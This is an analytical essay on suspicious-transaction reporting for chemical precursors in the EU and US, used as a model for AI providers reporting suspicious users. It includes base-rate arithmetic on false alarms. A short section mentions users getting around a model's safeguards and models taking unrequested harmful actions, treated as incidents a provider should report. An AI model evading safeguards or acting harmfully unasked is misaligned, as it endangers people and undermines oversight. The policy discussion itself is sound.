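# Suspicious activity reporting for AI services and the example of chemical precursor controls

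## Precursors, diversion and suspicious transactions

Suspicious activity reporting requires private firms to tell the authorities about customers whose dealings suggest a crime. In the chemical trade, this duty applies to sellers of precursors, which are chemicals that have lawful uses but can also be made into illegal drugs or explosives. Some proposals would put a similar duty on AI providers, the companies that run AI models and offer access to them through an app or a programming interface. Chemical sellers have worked under such rules for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what happens when a government asks businesses to watch their customers for a rare and serious harm.

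A purchase in Colorado in the summer of 2009 shows what the duty requires of a seller. Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver, bought beauty products at a store in Aurora, near Denver. An employee remembered him coming in over several days and asking for a lot, and asked him why. "I have a lot of girlfriends," Zazi reportedly answered. *Where Najibullah Zazi Allegedly Bought Bomb Supplies*, in the Denver magazine 5280, quotes the remark second-hand from a local television station. The answer is odd but not criminal, and any salon might stock the same goods.

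Zazi was building bombs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Najibullah Zazi Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Explosives* reports that he later admitted carrying explosives to New York that September as part of a plan to attack the subway. Al-Qaeda had trained him in Pakistan the year before. He threw the explosives away when he realised that the police were investigating him.

The store had not reported Zazi's purchases. Its chief executive, Karan Hoss, counted only two visits, about a month apart, and said his staff did not grasp what the purchase meant until FBI agents asked about large sales. The Nevada Appeal's *US indicts Denver man in al-Qaida-linked case* reports that the agents then found Zazi on the store's security tapes. The store therefore supplied good evidence, but only to an investigation that was already under way. Its staff also saw only part of the buying. The Los Angeles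 Times' *Judge orders alleged bomb plotter held* reports that the indictment accused Zazi and unnamed others of making large purchases from beauty supply stores. Spreading purchases over several buyers, sellers or days so that each looks ordinary is called split purchasing. Whether or not these men intended that effect, a clerk at one store could not have known the total.

Zazi bought products that a hairdresser might also buy. His purpose made the purchase dangerous, and a seller can only guess at a customer's purpose from how the customer behaves. *Pharmacy, Beauty & Pool Supply Threat Awareness* (2022), a poster from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists warning signs for shopkeepers, including nervousness, insistence on cash and several large purchases in a short time. It also cautions police that each of these behaviours is lawful in itself and may have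 an innocent explanation, and that no single one should be the sole basis for police action.

Online sellers can have even less evidence to judge a purchase by than the employee in Aurora, who saw the customer and a pile of goods and heard a strange answer. The Herald's *Devious Parsons Green bomber faces years jail* recounts that Ahmed Hassan, a teenager living with foster parents in England, bought a key ingredient of his bomb online with a gift voucher he had received as student of the year. The web shop had only the order and the voucher. The bomb partly exploded on a London train at Parsons Green in September 2017 and burned twenty-three passengers. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Parsons Green Tube Bomber Convicted* announced that a jury had convicted him of attempted murder.

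### The basic terms

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define precursor chemicals for the purposes of *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) as those that can produce homemade explosives through blending or chemical reaction. Drug officials use the word for the starting materials of illegal drugs. Which chemicals the law treats as precursors depends partly on chemistry and partly on policy. Under the 1988 convention against drug trafficking (United Nations, 1990), an expert board assesses each candidate substance before states vote on listing it. The board must consider how much lawful use the substance has and how easily both honest and criminal users could switch to something else.

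Diversion is the movement of lawfully traded goods into illegal use. It can happen anywhere along the supply chain, such as when a thief empties a warehouse, a front company orders a shipment, or a customer at the counter gives a false reason for buying. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is the independent body that oversees the UN drug treaties. In *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* (2025), it described the difficulty governments face in keeping these goods available to industry while keeping them out of illicit channels.

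Misuse usually happens after the sale, when the seller can no longer see the goods, so the law requires sellers to report suspicions without having to prove them. A suspicious transaction report is a seller's notice to an authority that a purchase or attempted purchase gives grounds to suspect illegal use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines a transaction as suspicious if, after considering all relevant factors, the seller has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chemical is meant for making explosives illegally.

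Reporting attempted purchases matters because a customer who is refused at one shop can try another. European law therefore lets sellers refuse a suspicious sale but requires them to report it whether or not they do, within 24 hours according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). But a report gives the authorities an individual's personal data based on a suspicion that may be wrong, and the European Union acknowledges in the regulation's preamble that this interferes with the right to privacy.

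### Three tools

Precursor rules combine limits on sales, know-your-customer duties and reports based on the seller's judgement. These tools differ mainly in who has to judge.

With a limit, lawmakers decide in advance who may buy a chemical, how much of it, or at what strength, and the clerk needs only to know the rule and read the label. The EU, for instance, bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above a set concentration, though member states may license some exceptions. Had a limit covered the products bought in Aurora, the buyer's remark about girlfriends would not have mattered. The drawback is that honest customers who want the stronger product must also go without or apply for a licence. Limits also do nothing about substances that are not on the list. The National Academies call the changes a policy causes in attackers' methods "displacement", whether attackers switch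 to another precursor, another kind of explosive or a different form of attack.

A know-your-customer duty makes the seller establish who the customer is and what the purchase is for. European Union law requires sellers of the most tightly restricted chemicals to ask business customers for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use, and then to assess whether that use fits the trade. Such a rule would have required some paperwork from a shuttle driver who claimed to run a salon. Buyers can still lie. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist obtained a farm chemical by pretending to need it for agriculture, and according to the National Academies his bomb killed eight people in Oslo. Even when a buyer lies successfully, the seller has a name and a date on file, which may help investigators when months pass between the sale and the attack.

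Reporting relies on the seller's judgement of the customer. The law can list warning signs, and the EU's list includes a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, which is a fair description of Zazi's answer. But shop staff still have to connect an odd remark with a bomb and report a customer who is almost certainly harmless. Hoss's account suggests that his staff did not make that connection. But in the EU, reporting can catch a purchase that breaks no limit, because it covers listed chemicals at strengths that anyone may buy, and professional customers as well as the public.

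The tools also support one another. An EU seller who checks a customer's story and has reasonable grounds to doubt it must file a report, which is far more useful to the police if it includes a verified name. The tools can be voluntary or compulsory. The American poster urges shopkeepers to ask for identification and report their concerns, while the European regulation requires sellers to report. The National Academies reserve the word "control" for mandatory restrictions on access and treat training, outreach and reporting as measures a government could require or encourage.

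### Origins

The international rules on reporting by precursor sellers come from drug law. Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations convention commits states to prevent diversion and to monitor international trade in the listed substances. States must work closely with everyone from manufacturers to retailers, who "shall inform the competent authorities of suspicious orders and transactions". UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories used a shared online system in 2025 to monitor 34,000 planned precursor shipments. Rules on explosives precursors followed bombings. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995, the US Congress ordered a study of how to control bomb-making materials. In 2007 and 2008 it mandated security rules for chemical facilities and for one common fertiliser chemical, but the fertiliser rule was still unfinished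 a decade later. The EU's first regulation took effect in 2014. Attackers then used homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon, and the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) cites these attacks as the background to the stricter regulation of 2019. The preamble to the 2019 regulation acknowledges that the earlier restrictions had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors".

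### What an AI provider sees

An AI provider sells no chemicals, and what it knows about a customer is quite different from what a shopkeeper knows. According to OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, the company collects account holders' names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with everything they type or upload, including files, images, audio and video. Because the provider's own model writes the answers, the provider can see both what the user asked for and what help they received.

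A chatbot provider can have much more evidence of a user's purpose than the store in Aurora had. Zazi gave the employee there one sentence about his purpose, while a chatbot user may write thousands. But the provider has less information in other respects. A name typed into a form is not a verified identity, and the provider cannot see whether a user who asks about a chemical ever buys it. When another company builds a product on the provider's model, the user is that company's customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a workaround in which OpenAI can block a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one of the developer's users, over suspicious biological or chemical activity. The developer then has to stop that person from opening a new account. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so there may be no provider monitoring its use.

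Two different things might call for a report. One is a stated intention to hurt someone, such as a threat against a former colleague or a plan to attack a school. The apparent will to do harm is what matters, and the user may request only trivial information or none at all. Police forces have long experience with threats, and a report may give them a person, a target and perhaps a date. The hard part is telling a real plan from fiction, a joke or venting.

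The other kind of signal is a series of harmless-looking requests that together build a dangerous capability. A user asks how a laboratory technique works, some days later why a step keeps failing, and later still about equipment. A biology student might send any or all of these messages. They contain no threat and identify no victim to warn, so recognising the danger takes someone who understands what the requests make possible together. This kind more closely resembles a precursor purchase, where each item is ordinary but the combination is worrying. The shopkeepers' poster covers both kinds, telling staff to notice talk of violence as well as unusual buying.

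OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes a related point about violence, that a single message may look harmless while a pattern within or across conversations does not. A pattern can therefore reveal an intention too, and the two signals will sometimes appear together, but they call for different referral thresholds, the level of suspicion at which a firm passes a case to the authorities. OpenAI says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. That standard is already hard to apply to violent talk. OpenAI told the Canadian government that in 2025 it had banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, but had not found grounds for a referral. The standard hardly works for a slow accumulation of technical knowledge, because someone months away from a weapon poses no imminent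 risk. OpenAI's wording on biological misuse is looser. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* promises monitoring and possible suspension of accounts, and says that the company may notify law enforcement "in egregious cases".

### Reports about users and reports about systems

A suspicious use report is the AI counterpart of the suspicious transaction report. In it, a provider notifies an authority about a user whose pattern of requests suggests serious harm. An incident report covers a failure or dangerous behaviour of the provider's own system. The provider has an incident to report if its model gives out instructions that its safeguards should have blocked, or takes harmful actions that nobody asked for, even when every user involved meant well.

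People easily confuse suspicious use reports with incident reports, because "reporting" in AI policy can mean either and one event can call for both. If a user gets around a model's safeguards and collects dangerous material, the police may need to know about the user. A safety regulator needs to know about the flaw in the safeguards, which other users may soon find, and has little need for the first user's name. A suspicious use report also intrudes on the privacy of a customer, who may be innocent and may never learn of it, whereas an incident report can often leave customers out and mainly exposes the firm. A provider could therefore be willing to file suspicious use reports but slow to file incident reports.

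Chemical law has a rough parallel. Besides suspicious transactions, the EU regulation requires sellers to report significant disappearances and thefts from their own stock, even if they have no suspect to name. The parallel is limited because a missing drum of chemicals is much easier to notice than a fault in a model's behaviour.

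## How the chemical rules work, from sale to report

Suppose a man asks a wholesaler in the European Union for a concentrated form of a chemical that hairdressers use. He says he owns a salon. Whether the wholesaler may sell it to him depends on the product and on what kind of customer he is. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors*, which has applied since February 2021.

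The regulation contains two lists of nine substances each. Above a set concentration, the law calls a substance on the stricter list a "restricted explosives precursor" and bans the public from buying, possessing or using it. Anyone may buy the substances on the other list, but sellers must watch those sales. "Regulated explosives precursor" is a wider term that covers anything on either list at any strength, except for complex mixtures that contain only traces. Sellers must check who is buying a restricted precursor and must report suspicions about any regulated one.

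Such lists go out of date when attackers switch chemicals. The European Commission can add a substance to the reporting list, or change a concentration limit, through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It cannot add a substance to the stricter list this way, so a new EU-wide ban needs full legislation. In principle, the EU can therefore extend the reporting duty to a new chemical faster than it can impose a ban. A country worried about an unlisted chemical can restrict it at home immediately, though the Commission may later tell it to withdraw the measure.

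### Checking the customer

If the man in the example wanted the chemical for himself, he would need a licence. Member states may issue licences for only four of the nine restricted substances, and only up to a second, higher concentration limit. The licensing authority must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how he would store it and whether he has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A list that the European Commission published in November 2025 shows that 17 of 28 countries (the EU members and Norway) have outright bans, while eight offer licences.

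A seller who accepts a licence must write on it how much the customer bought, so that the next shop can see what earlier shops sold. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) explain that a seller can then notice if someone's purchases add up to more than the licence allows them to hold. The guidelines also treat it as a possible warning sign if a customer refuses to let the seller check the licence with the authority that issued it. Recording purchases on the licence is a simple way to detect split purchasing, but it covers only licence holders, whom the state has already vetted.

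But the man says he owns a salon, and businesses need no licence. The regulation's term for such a customer is "professional user", meaning a person or organisation with a demonstrable need for the chemical in their trade, business or profession. Part-time farming counts, whatever the size of the land, so the Norwegian bomber's farming story would have fitted this category. For the salon owner, the wholesaler must carry out the know-your-customer check on identity, trade and intended use, and ask for the business's address and any tax or registration number. The regulation includes a model form on which the customer states the use and signs a declaration that it is legitimate.

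Sellers should ask the employer to confirm that a customer has authority to buy for the business, even if the customer's answers are convincing. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a university student who knows the university's address and tax number and talks knowledgeably about how laboratories use the product. The student may seem like a professional user but probably has no right to order for the university.

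The seller may skip these checks for a repeat customer, such as a salon that orders each month, if it has verified the customer within the past year and the new order does not "significantly deviate" from earlier ones. The signs of a deviation listed in the draft guidelines include a much bigger quantity without a logical explanation, or a change of address, delivery method, payment method or contact details. These changes can be innocent, since businesses move and change banks, but they are reasons to ask the questions again.

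The seller must keep the information for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request. For online and telephone orders, the draft guidelines recommend that the seller ask for a scan of the customer's identity document before completing the sale. A delivery driver can check the document again at the door, but the seller remains responsible if the driver makes a mistake.

### From suspicion to report

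So far, the wholesaler has mostly followed a procedure. Deciding whether the man is suspicious takes more judgement. The European Union tells sellers to consider all the circumstances and in particular whether a customer:

- is unclear about the intended use;
- is unfamiliar with the use or cannot plausibly explain it;
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use;
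- will not prove their identity, address or professional status;
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The regulation does not weight these signs. One might be enough, and a seller may also report something not on the list.

A seller can doubt a customer's story without suspecting that the customer wants to make a bomb. For example, a hobbyist might pose as a business to get a stronger product for a harmless project. The wholesaler would have good reason to doubt the stated use, and the regulation allows it to refuse the sale. It is less clear whether the wholesaler must also report the hobbyist. The article on customer checks states that sellers "shall report such transactions", but it refers to the reporting article, which concerns suspected explosives. The draft guidelines are narrower, calling for a report when there are reasonable grounds to suspect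 explosives. A seller who followed them closely might therefore not report the hobbyist, though a cautious one would.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the seller considers the transaction suspicious. The report must give the customer's identity if possible and every detail that caused the suspicion. The seller sends it to a national contact point in the country where the purchase or attempt took place. Contact points must be reachable day and night. Most of those on the European Commission's list are police units, though Latvia uses its state security service. Germany has sixteen, one for each federal state.

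Someone who tries to buy precursors at one shop in Aachen and another across the border in Liège could therefore prompt two reports, one to the police of North Rhine-Westphalia and one to the Belgian federal police. The regulation requires the Commission to give guidance on how contact points share information, but it doesn't set up a common database of sales. The two forces would have to connect the cases themselves, and if neither shop found the customer suspicious, neither force would receive a report.

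A seller's failure to report is hard to punish because the deadline depends on the seller's own suspicion, so a clerk who noticed nothing has missed no deadline. Inspectors can more easily check whether the seller has prepared its staff. Shops must be able to show that sales staff know which products the law covers and have been instructed on the rules, and all sellers must have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions. Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Hungary relies on administrative law, including fines, while Latvia also uses its criminal law.

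An online marketplace must tell its sellers about the rules, help ensure that they check their customers, and detect and report suspicious transactions itself. It may see a pattern that a single shop would miss, because one account can order from several of its sellers. The regulation requires detection procedures that suit the setting. It does not expressly require a marketplace to combine an account's orders from different sellers, but a strict inspector could argue that suitable procedures would include this. According to the draft guidelines, the rules also bind sellers outside the EU that supply customers inside it.

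The European Commission had to evaluate the regulation by February 2026, and that month its counter-terrorism agenda described the review as still in progress. *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission's internal security strategy, had promised a legislative proposal during 2026. The 2019 rules remain in force until the Parliament and the member states agree on new ones.

### Unusual orders in the United States

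The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* applies to companies that make, distribute, import or export certain drug precursors. They must identify the other party to a transaction and keep a record for two years. They must also report to the Attorney General any order involving an "extraordinary quantity", an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or any other circumstance that they believe may point to illegal use.

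Only the last of these depends on what the seller believes about the customer. Under the American wording, an extraordinarily large order is reportable even if the seller is sure that the buyer is an honest factory. The European definition always requires reasonable grounds for suspecting that the chemical is meant for a bomb. The American wording should be easier to apply, at least for a company with enough regular trade to know what an ordinary order looks like. It is also likely to produce more reports about legitimate buyers.

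Under the American law, the Attorney General can also give a company a description of a particular person. If that person later tries to buy, the company must report it and may not complete the sale without the Attorney General's approval. The company only has to recognise the match, without judging for itself whether the customer is suspicious. The EU regulation on explosives has no comparable procedure. American companies must also report every regulated sale of a machine for making tablets or filling capsules, however ordinary the buyer seems.

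In practice, companies report to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA's August 2023 guidance letter, *Reporting Regulated Transactions Involving Listed Chemicals*, reminds them to tell the head of the local DEA office about a suspicious order orally at the "earliest practicable opportunity", which gives agents a chance to act before delivery. A written report with the details must follow within 15 days. The oral report has no fixed deadline in hours, unlike reports in Europe, so a dispute over a late call would depend on what was practicable.

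Under the U.S. Code, a company breaks the law if it negligently fails to keep a required record or make a required report, even if it did not mean to hide anything. The usual sanction is a civil penalty. Negligence is easier to prove than deliberate concealment, so a company that never looked at its orders would have trouble using ignorance as a defense.

### Cold medicine and the logbook

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and a starting material for methamphetamine. Many small drug producers once bought it in pharmacies, where clerks could hardly tell whether a customer had a cold. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, therefore relies on a fixed limit on purchases and a record of who bought what. It also covers two related ingredients, ephedrine and phenylpropanolamine.

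The eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the current rules. A store must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. It may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams of the active ingredient a day across all purchases. The buyer shows photo identification and signs a logbook that records the product, the amount, the buyer's name and address, and the time. The only sale exempt from the logbook is a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine. The store keeps each entry for at least two years.

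The buyer signs beside a warning that a false entry can bring up to five years in prison. The store must train its sales staff and certify every year that it has done so. These rules do not require the store to report a customer who behaves oddly. A nervous customer who pays cash for a permitted amount can have the medicine after signing.

Mail-order sellers must check a copy of the buyer's identification before shipping and may sell one person no more than 7.5 grams in 30 days. With a few exceptions, they must also send the DEA a monthly report listing every sale, suspicious or not, with the buyer's name and address and the quantity sold. These reports show the DEA thousands of ordinary purchases, but they also let it compare purchases across sellers, which no single seller could do.

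Police and the DEA may see the logbook, but Congress barred anyone from using the information except to enforce the drug laws or recall a product. A store that gives the records to the police in good faith is immune from civil suits unless it was grossly negligent or did something wrong on purpose. Without this immunity, a pharmacist might worry that a customer would sue over the disclosure of what they bought.

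The federal logbook does little to detect split purchasing at the time of sale. Each store may keep its own logbook, or a chain may keep its records in one central place. If a customer buys from two unconnected pharmacies on the same day, each records its sale correctly without knowing about the other sale. The daily limit applies to each seller separately. Federal law also limits each buyer to nine grams in 30 days, but a clerk with a paper logbook cannot check whether a customer has exceeded that limit.

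Stores do not have to consult their own logbook before a sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21, Food and Drugs*, a seller that exceeds the daily limit commits an offence only if it knows it is doing so, "independent of consulting the logbook". This protects a clerk who forgot an entry from that morning, but it also means the paper logbook is useful mainly to investigators, like the security tapes at the store in Aurora.

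### How NPLEx joins sales

Many states have closed part of this gap with the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic logbook that pharmacies share. The makers of pseudoephedrine medicines pay for it. State laws require pharmacies to use it, but federal law does not. Under the eCFR, federal rules override state law only if the two conflict, and a pharmacy may use a state record as its federal logbook if it contains the same information.

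The clerk enters the buyer's identification and the product before completing the sale. The system looks up what that person has bought at other connected pharmacies, including those in other participating states, and adds the new purchase to the total. If the total is within the federal and state limits, the sale goes ahead and the system records it. If not, the clerk sees a message to stop the sale. A clerk who feels threatened by the customer can override the block, and the system records the override. Police can search the records and set up alerts for particular buyers.

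NPLEx thus stops a purchase that would look ordinary to any single pharmacy. A similar system for beauty supplies could have added up Zazi's visits to different stores around Denver. It would have had more trouble with purchases by other people on his behalf, because the software adds up purchases by identity. It can't distinguish a group whose members each stay under the limit, or one person using several false identities, from unrelated customers buying cold medicine.

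The system also makes mistakes that a good pharmacist would avoid. It can block a sale to a parent buying for a family with allergies, and it will approve a small purchase by someone who has just asked the clerk a strange question.

### Shipments between countries

Companies trade large quantities of precursors across borders, and an exporter may know very little about a buyer on another continent. Under the 1988 UN drug convention, a country can ask for advance notice of shipments of closely controlled precursors. The exporting country's authority then sends its counterpart in the importing country a pre-export notice listing the exporter, the importer, the chemical, the quantity and the expected point of entry. The INCB runs PEN Online, the system governments use to exchange these notices.

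Officials in the importing country can check whether the buyer exists, whether it has a permit and whether it could plausibly need the amount ordered. A local inspector can visit the address of a front company whose website might fool an exporter thousands of kilometres away. If the importing authority objects, the exporting country can stop the shipment before it leaves.

The procedure depends on the importing country replying to the notice. EU law on drug precursors gives it 15 working days, after which the exporting country may allow the shipment if it has heard no objection. A suspicious shipment can therefore go ahead because an overworked office in the importing country did not reply in time. The INCB can press governments to use the system and reply promptly, but it cannot fine those that do not.

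The U.S. Code's *Notification, suspension of shipment, and penalties with respect to importation and exportation* also requires importers and exporters of listed chemicals to notify the U.S. Attorney General at least 15 days before a transaction. The rules are lighter for established relationships, but the authorities first collect information about them. The eCFR requires traders to supply details including the customer's type of business, the length of the relationship and the number of transactions in the past year.

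The 2005 act extended these checks to the customers of importers and exporters. A reputable importer could still sell to a disreputable buyer. According to the DEA, importers and exporters must now also provide advance information about the customer who will receive the chemicals. If that customer is new, the DEA has 15 days to review the notice before the sale goes through.

### Chemicals that are not on the list

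When drug producers switch to unlisted chemicals, governments need time to identify and assess the substitutes before they can list them. The EU's drugs agency, the EUDA, carried out its first assessments of this kind in 2025 (EUDA, 2026). They led to controls on nine more precursors from September 2026, eight of which are used to make synthetic stimulants called cathinones.

Voluntary monitoring can cover some of the time before the law controls a chemical that traffickers have started using. The EU's rules on drug precursors provide for a list of these chemicals, called non-scheduled substances, that traffickers are known to use. Companies can watch for unusual orders and report them to the authorities. The list is easier to update than a regulation and puts no licensing burden on the many honest buyers. But a company that ignores it breaks no law, and companies that knowingly sell to traffickers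 have no reason to cooperate.

The EU is also revising its compulsory rules. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the two that cover drug precursors inside the EU and in trade with other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission wants to reduce paperwork and adapt more easily to changes in the drug market. The draft would ban some "designer precursors", close chemical relatives of controlled substances that producers use to get around the lists, with safeguards for legitimate research. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported in November that two parliamentary committees had backed the plans by 85 votes to four. Online marketplaces would have to verify that a seller is authorised before its listing appears. The current explosives regulation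 only requires marketplaces to inform sellers and help ensure that sellers comply.

For explosives precursors in ordinary American shops, the federal government relies heavily on persuasion. CISA and the FBI run the Bomb-Making Materials Awareness Program, which teaches shop staff which products attackers have misused and what suspicious buying can look like. For example, CISA has a poster for pharmacies, beauty suppliers and pool shops. Displaying it costs a shop little, and an alert employee can call the police about any product, whether or not it is on a list. The weakness is that a shop can choose not to display the poster, nobody has to check how many employees have read it, and a shop that does not call faces no penalty under the programme.

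### The schemes side by side

The table sets out the main features of each scheme. "Joined" means that someone can see one buyer's purchases from different sellers together.

| Scheme | What triggers action | Who decides | Who receives the report | Are sales joined? | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU explosives precursors | A restricted sale triggers checks; reasonable grounds to suspect bomb-making trigger a report | Lawmakers set the limits; the seller or marketplace judges suspicion | National contact point, usually the police | Only through amounts written on private buyers' licences | Each member state sets its own |
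| US unusual orders for drug precursors | Extraordinary quantity, uncommon payment or delivery, another sign of illegal use, or a person the government has described | The seller, or the Attorney General for a described person | DEA | No common sales record | Civil penalty, even for negligence |
| US pharmacy sales under federal law | A logged sale requires identification; the daily limit caps the amount | Congress, through a fixed limit | No routine report; police and DEA can see the logbook | No, except within a chain that keeps central records | No duty to report suspicion; a negligent failure to keep the logbook is unlawful |
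| US mail-order sales | Almost every sale | Nobody needs to judge suspicion | DEA, every month | The DEA can compare reports from different sellers | Civil penalty, even for negligence |
| NPLEx | A purchase that would take the buyer over the limit | Software applies the limit; the clerk can override a block for safety | Police can search records and set alerts | Yes, across connected pharmacies | Depends on state law; no separate duty to report suspicion |
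| Pre-export notices | A planned shipment of a controlled precursor | The exporting and importing governments | The importing country's authority, through the INCB's system | Notices are in one system, but it does not cover domestic sales | No fine from the INCB; companies answer to national law |
| EU voluntary monitoring | An unusual order for a chemical outside the legal lists | The company | National authorities | No | None |
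| US outreach to shops | Odd behaviour or an unusual purchase | Shop staff | Police or FBI | No | None under the programme |

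## Why most alarms are false, and why firms report too much or too little

Almost everyone who buys a precursor has a lawful use for it. When the people a check is meant to find are rare enough, most of its alarms are false, even if it is seldom wrong about any one person. The same arithmetic applies to a shop assistant's hunch, a bank's software and an AI provider's filter.

The base rate, b, is the share of all customers or users who really intend harm. Let s be the share of those people whom the check flags, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the precision of the check, meaning the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous:

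precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a restricted chemical has 100,000 purchases a year, ten of them by diverters, and a check catches 90% of the diverters but wrongly flags 1% of the other purchases. The check produces nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of reports that are correct, is only 0.9%. Inferring that about 90% of the reports are correct because the check catches 90% of diverters is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

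A chat service has far more users, and probably a smaller share of attackers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose 120 of those users are attackers, and a filter catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 119 attackers and 1.2 million innocent people. The police could not investigate 1.2 million people a week, so suppose that staff first read the flagged conversations and keep 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. About 107 attackers and 12,000 innocent users remain. The precision is about 0.9%, as in the chemical example, even though the filter was more accurate and people checked its work. At five minutes per conversation, the checking would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers.

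### What changes the odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is dangerous equal the odds before the check multiplied by s / f, where s is the share of dangerous people the check flags and f is the share of harmless people it flags. The chemical check multiplies the odds by 90, from one diverter per 10,000 honest purchases to about one per 111. The chat filter multiplies them by 990, but they start at one attacker per ten million users, so they rise only to about one per 10,100.

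| Assumed case | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical with 100,000 purchases and 10 diverters | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Rarely used chemical with 1,000 purchases and 10 diverters | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Longer list with 1,000,000 purchases and 12 diverters | 11 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Chat service, filter alone | 119 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
| Chat service, ten times as many attackers, filter alone | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
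| Chat service, filter and one review | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Chat service, filter and two independent reviews | 96 | 120 | 44% |

The choice of goods can matter more than the quality of the check. A chemical that few people need is much easier to watch than a salon product, because fewer honest buyers can be flagged by mistake. Lengthening the list adds more honest buyers. In the table, the longer list covers ten times as many purchases but only two more diverters. A government might accept that to keep up with displacement, but its investigators would have ten times as many false reports to deal with.

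Catching a larger share of attackers hardly improves precision. If the chat filter caught all 120 attackers, it would find one more person and the false flags would stay the same. Reducing the share of users wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove more than a million false flags. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that looks for intruders in computer systems.

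Further reviews help, but each one misses some real attackers. The last row of the table also assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both read the same conversation, both could easily mistake a novelist researching a plot for an attacker. A second stage is more useful if it brings in new evidence, such as what the user has bought. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting may produce more evidence about a user who is slowly acquiring technical knowledge, but it is a bad idea if the user has threatened to attack a school tomorrow.

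The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, the financial version of suspicious transaction reports. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes two ways for American banks to add evidence. The first lets banks share information with each other about possible launderers and terrorists, but only about 65,000 of the year's 4.8 million reports referred to it. The second starts from people whom the police already have credible evidence to suspect. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent financial institutions requests about 6,883 such people, and the institutions found 64,259 matches. The base rate among these people is far higher than among bank customers in general. American chemical law uses the same idea when the Attorney General gives a seller a description of a particular person.

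A check can be worth keeping even if most of its alarms are false. A one-in-a-hundred chance that someone is making a bomb may well justify a phone call or a look at police records, though not a dawn raid. The right threshold for reporting someone therefore depends partly on what the police will do with the report, and on what happens to the 99 people who were not making a bomb.

### The "crying wolf" model

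These calculations treat a check's error rates as fixed, but firms partly choose them. A clerk or a bank can report at the slightest suspicion, or only when nearly certain, and will consider the consequences of each. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models this choice for banks and money laundering.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, and then decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. The government then chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

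Suppose that a suspicious-looking transfer has a one in 50 chance of being laundering and a clean-looking one has a one in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that the government discovers the truth about 1% of unreported transfers, and that a report costs the bank $50 in staff time. If the fine for failing to report laundering is $100,000, not reporting a suspicious transfer costs the bank only $20 on average, so it neither monitors transfers nor reports them. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting costs an average of $200 for a suspicious transfer and $10 for a clean one. As long as monitoring is cheap, the bank looks carefully and reports only the suspicious transfers. If the fine is $10 million, not reporting a clean transfer costs $100 on average, so the bank reports everything, and the government can no longer tell from a report which transfers are suspicious.

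Takáts calls this "crying wolf". The highest fine that avoids it is

highest useful fine = c / (q × i)

where c is the cost of a report, q the chance that a clean-looking transfer is really laundering, and i the chance that the government uncovers the truth about a transfer nobody reported. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started. Society ends up worse off than with no fines at all, since the bank has paid to produce useless reports.

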